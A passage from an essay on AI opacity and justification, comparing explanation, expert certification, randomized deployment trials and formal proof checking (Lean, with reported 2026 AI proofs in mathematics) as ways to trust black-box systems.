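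Koskinen answers that scientists justify a claim by giving evidence and arguments that others can check, not by describing their own thinking. The evidence and arguments need not resemble the thinking that first led to the claim. Peters responds with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She cites amyloid plaques (protein deposits associated with the disease), her training on thousands of scans, and her accurate record. Peters says an AI system could give the same three reasons.

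Whether another radiologist can check the diagnosis depends on what the system highlights. If it highlights plaques, she can look at them and judge whether they support the diagnosis, regardless of what the system computed. But if it highlights a pattern that nobody has connected with the disease, she cannot make that judgment, and only the training and the record support the diagnosis.

People can also answer questions and face consequences. A hospital can ask the radiologist what would have changed her mind, and she can lose her license if she is careless. Peters concedes that people can also make their later decisions match the reasons they have given. A manager who tells an applicant that his card balance was too high has some reason to treat the next applicant's balance the same way. A SHAP explanation doesn't change how the lender's network decides later cases, although the engineers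 could retrain it. Anyone can question a language model, but its answers may not describe how it reached its decision.

There are also practical reasons to test machines more strictly than people, and they hold even if human minds are not transparent. Different radiologists make different mistakes, so a colleague can often catch them, while a model used in 1,000 hospitals may make the same mistake in all of them. Exam results are also stronger evidence about people. Someone who passes a radiology exam can almost certainly recognize everyday objects, but a model's success on hard questions is weaker evidence that it can answer easy ones.

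### Certification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each field certify black-box systems, and that developers stop trying to explain them to users. The experts would agree on standard tests, form review panels with their own criteria, and document how a system performs under controlled conditions. They would also keep records of its accuracy in different settings, and other experts could challenge the results. Research into how models work would continue, but users would not have to wait for it.

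Afroogh and colleagues compare this with paracetamol (acetaminophen), which people have used for more than a century although researchers still do not fully know how it relieves pain. Clinical tests showed that it works. Patients also cannot evaluate the pharmacology behind a prescription, so they trust their doctor and pharmacist. Afroogh and colleagues argue that people could likewise rely on AI outputs that experts they already trust have verified.

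Von Eschenbach considered a similar arrangement and pointed out that a patient who accepts a system on expert advice is trusting the experts, and may remain skeptical of the system itself. He does not object to this, and concludes that companies and institutions should focus on deserving trust. He thinks people can then ask them for reasons in ordinary language, which makes the double standard less of a concern. The patient may not mind the difference if the experts are competent and independent. But certification gives her no protection if the experts depend on the developer for money or never hear about the system's failures.

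The proposal also combines two kinds of checking with different requirements. In some passages, experts verify individual outputs before anyone relies on them. These experts must be able to judge an answer without being swayed by it, which was difficult for the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions about mammograms. In other passages, experts certify the whole system after testing it. They do not have to check every answer, but the tests must resemble the cases the system will be used on.

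### What a drug trial measures

Suppose a system that reads scans is right 98 percent of the time on images from one type of scanner and 60 percent of the time on images from another. At the hospital that tests it, 95 percent of the images come from the first type, so its overall accuracy is about 96 percent. At a second hospital, 30 percent of the images come from the first type, so the system is right about 71 percent of the time. Testing it on another million images at the first hospital would not have shown this lower accuracy.

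Drug trials have a similar weakness, since they often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses. But researchers have biological reasons to expect a drug to act roughly the same way in most human bodies. They have less reason to expect a model to work the same way in most hospitals, since it may have learned from the habits of one. Afroogh and colleagues mention systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of the disease. Such a system might respond to whether doctors have ordered the blood tests they use when they already suspect sepsis, and could fail at a hospital with different routines.

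Sometimes the test data has the same flaw as the training data. Durán and Pozzi discuss a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with high accuracy. They consider it reliable but say that nobody should trust its outputs, because it would be unjust to sentence people for the shape of their nose. Its reliability is also doubtful. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West noticed that the photographs of the two groups came from different kinds of sources, and suggested that the network had learned to recognize smiles.

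A drug trial also shows what the drug does, because researchers give it to some people at random and withhold it from others. An ordinary test of a model on old records shows only how well the model's predictions match what happened under the care patients received at the time. The pneumonia model could pass such a test and still cause deaths if a hospital used it to send asthma patients home.

The equivalent of a drug trial would be to randomly assign some hospitals to use the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those at other hospitals. This would show the causal effect of using the model, just as the heart trial showed the effect of prescribing the drugs, without anyone having to understand the model. The comparison with medicine therefore supports using opaque models after trials of this kind, which is a much stricter condition than good accuracy on past cases.

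Knowledge of mechanisms still helps in cases that a trial cannot cover. Researchers could not ethically give people overdoses of paracetamol to test treatments. They do not fully know how the drug relieves pain, but they know that the liver turns some of it into a poison and that a large dose uses up the substance that neutralizes the poison. Doctors treat an overdose with acetylcysteine, which helps the liver make more of that substance. Similarly, someone who notices the asthma term in the pneumonia model can stop the hospital from using the model before any patients die in a trial.

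### Proofs that nobody has to understand

In mathematics, people can check an AI's work without understanding how the system produced it or relying on its track record. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,051, without knowing how someone found them. Proof checkers such as Lean allow a similar check of whole proofs. A person or an AI system writes every definition and step in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel is short enough for experts to read, and anyone with the proof file can repeat the check.

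In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Because a computer has checked the proof, people can be sure it is valid without understanding the agents or trusting OpenAI.

The prover's record does not matter either. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had tried. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Progress on fewer than one problem in ten is no reason to doubt a proof that a checker has accepted. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code that a checker could verify, and readers had to judge the rest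 in the usual way.

Koskinen's argument allows for this, because she agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when scientists use AI to come up with an idea and then justify the idea by other means. The checker provides a separate justification that anyone can examine. The lender has no such justification, because no program can prove that an applicant will repay.

A proof checker establishes that a theorem, as written, follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that it means what people think it means. For example, Lean's main library defines division by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a valid theorem there, and a reader unaware of this could misunderstand a result that involves division. The exact statement also mattered for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's proof applies to a fluid under a smooth outside force, and in November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released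 a separate proof for a fluid without one. Someone has to read the two statements to know what each proof shows.

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map, by checking far more cases than a person could. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that their unhappiness mostly reflected a continuing wish to understand the proof, rather than doubts about whether it was correct.

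The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now ask for evidence of understanding. For the 2027 conference, authors must submit a video of one of them explaining the work, though they may use AI to produce it. The program committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. Even if a checker had verified every proof, the committee would still have to decide which papers deserve other researchers' time.

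Understanding also helps mathematicians with the next problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of another famous problem. The other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November. A mathematician working on the mass gap can safely use the result without understanding its proof, but has to understand the proof to judge whether any of its ideas might help.
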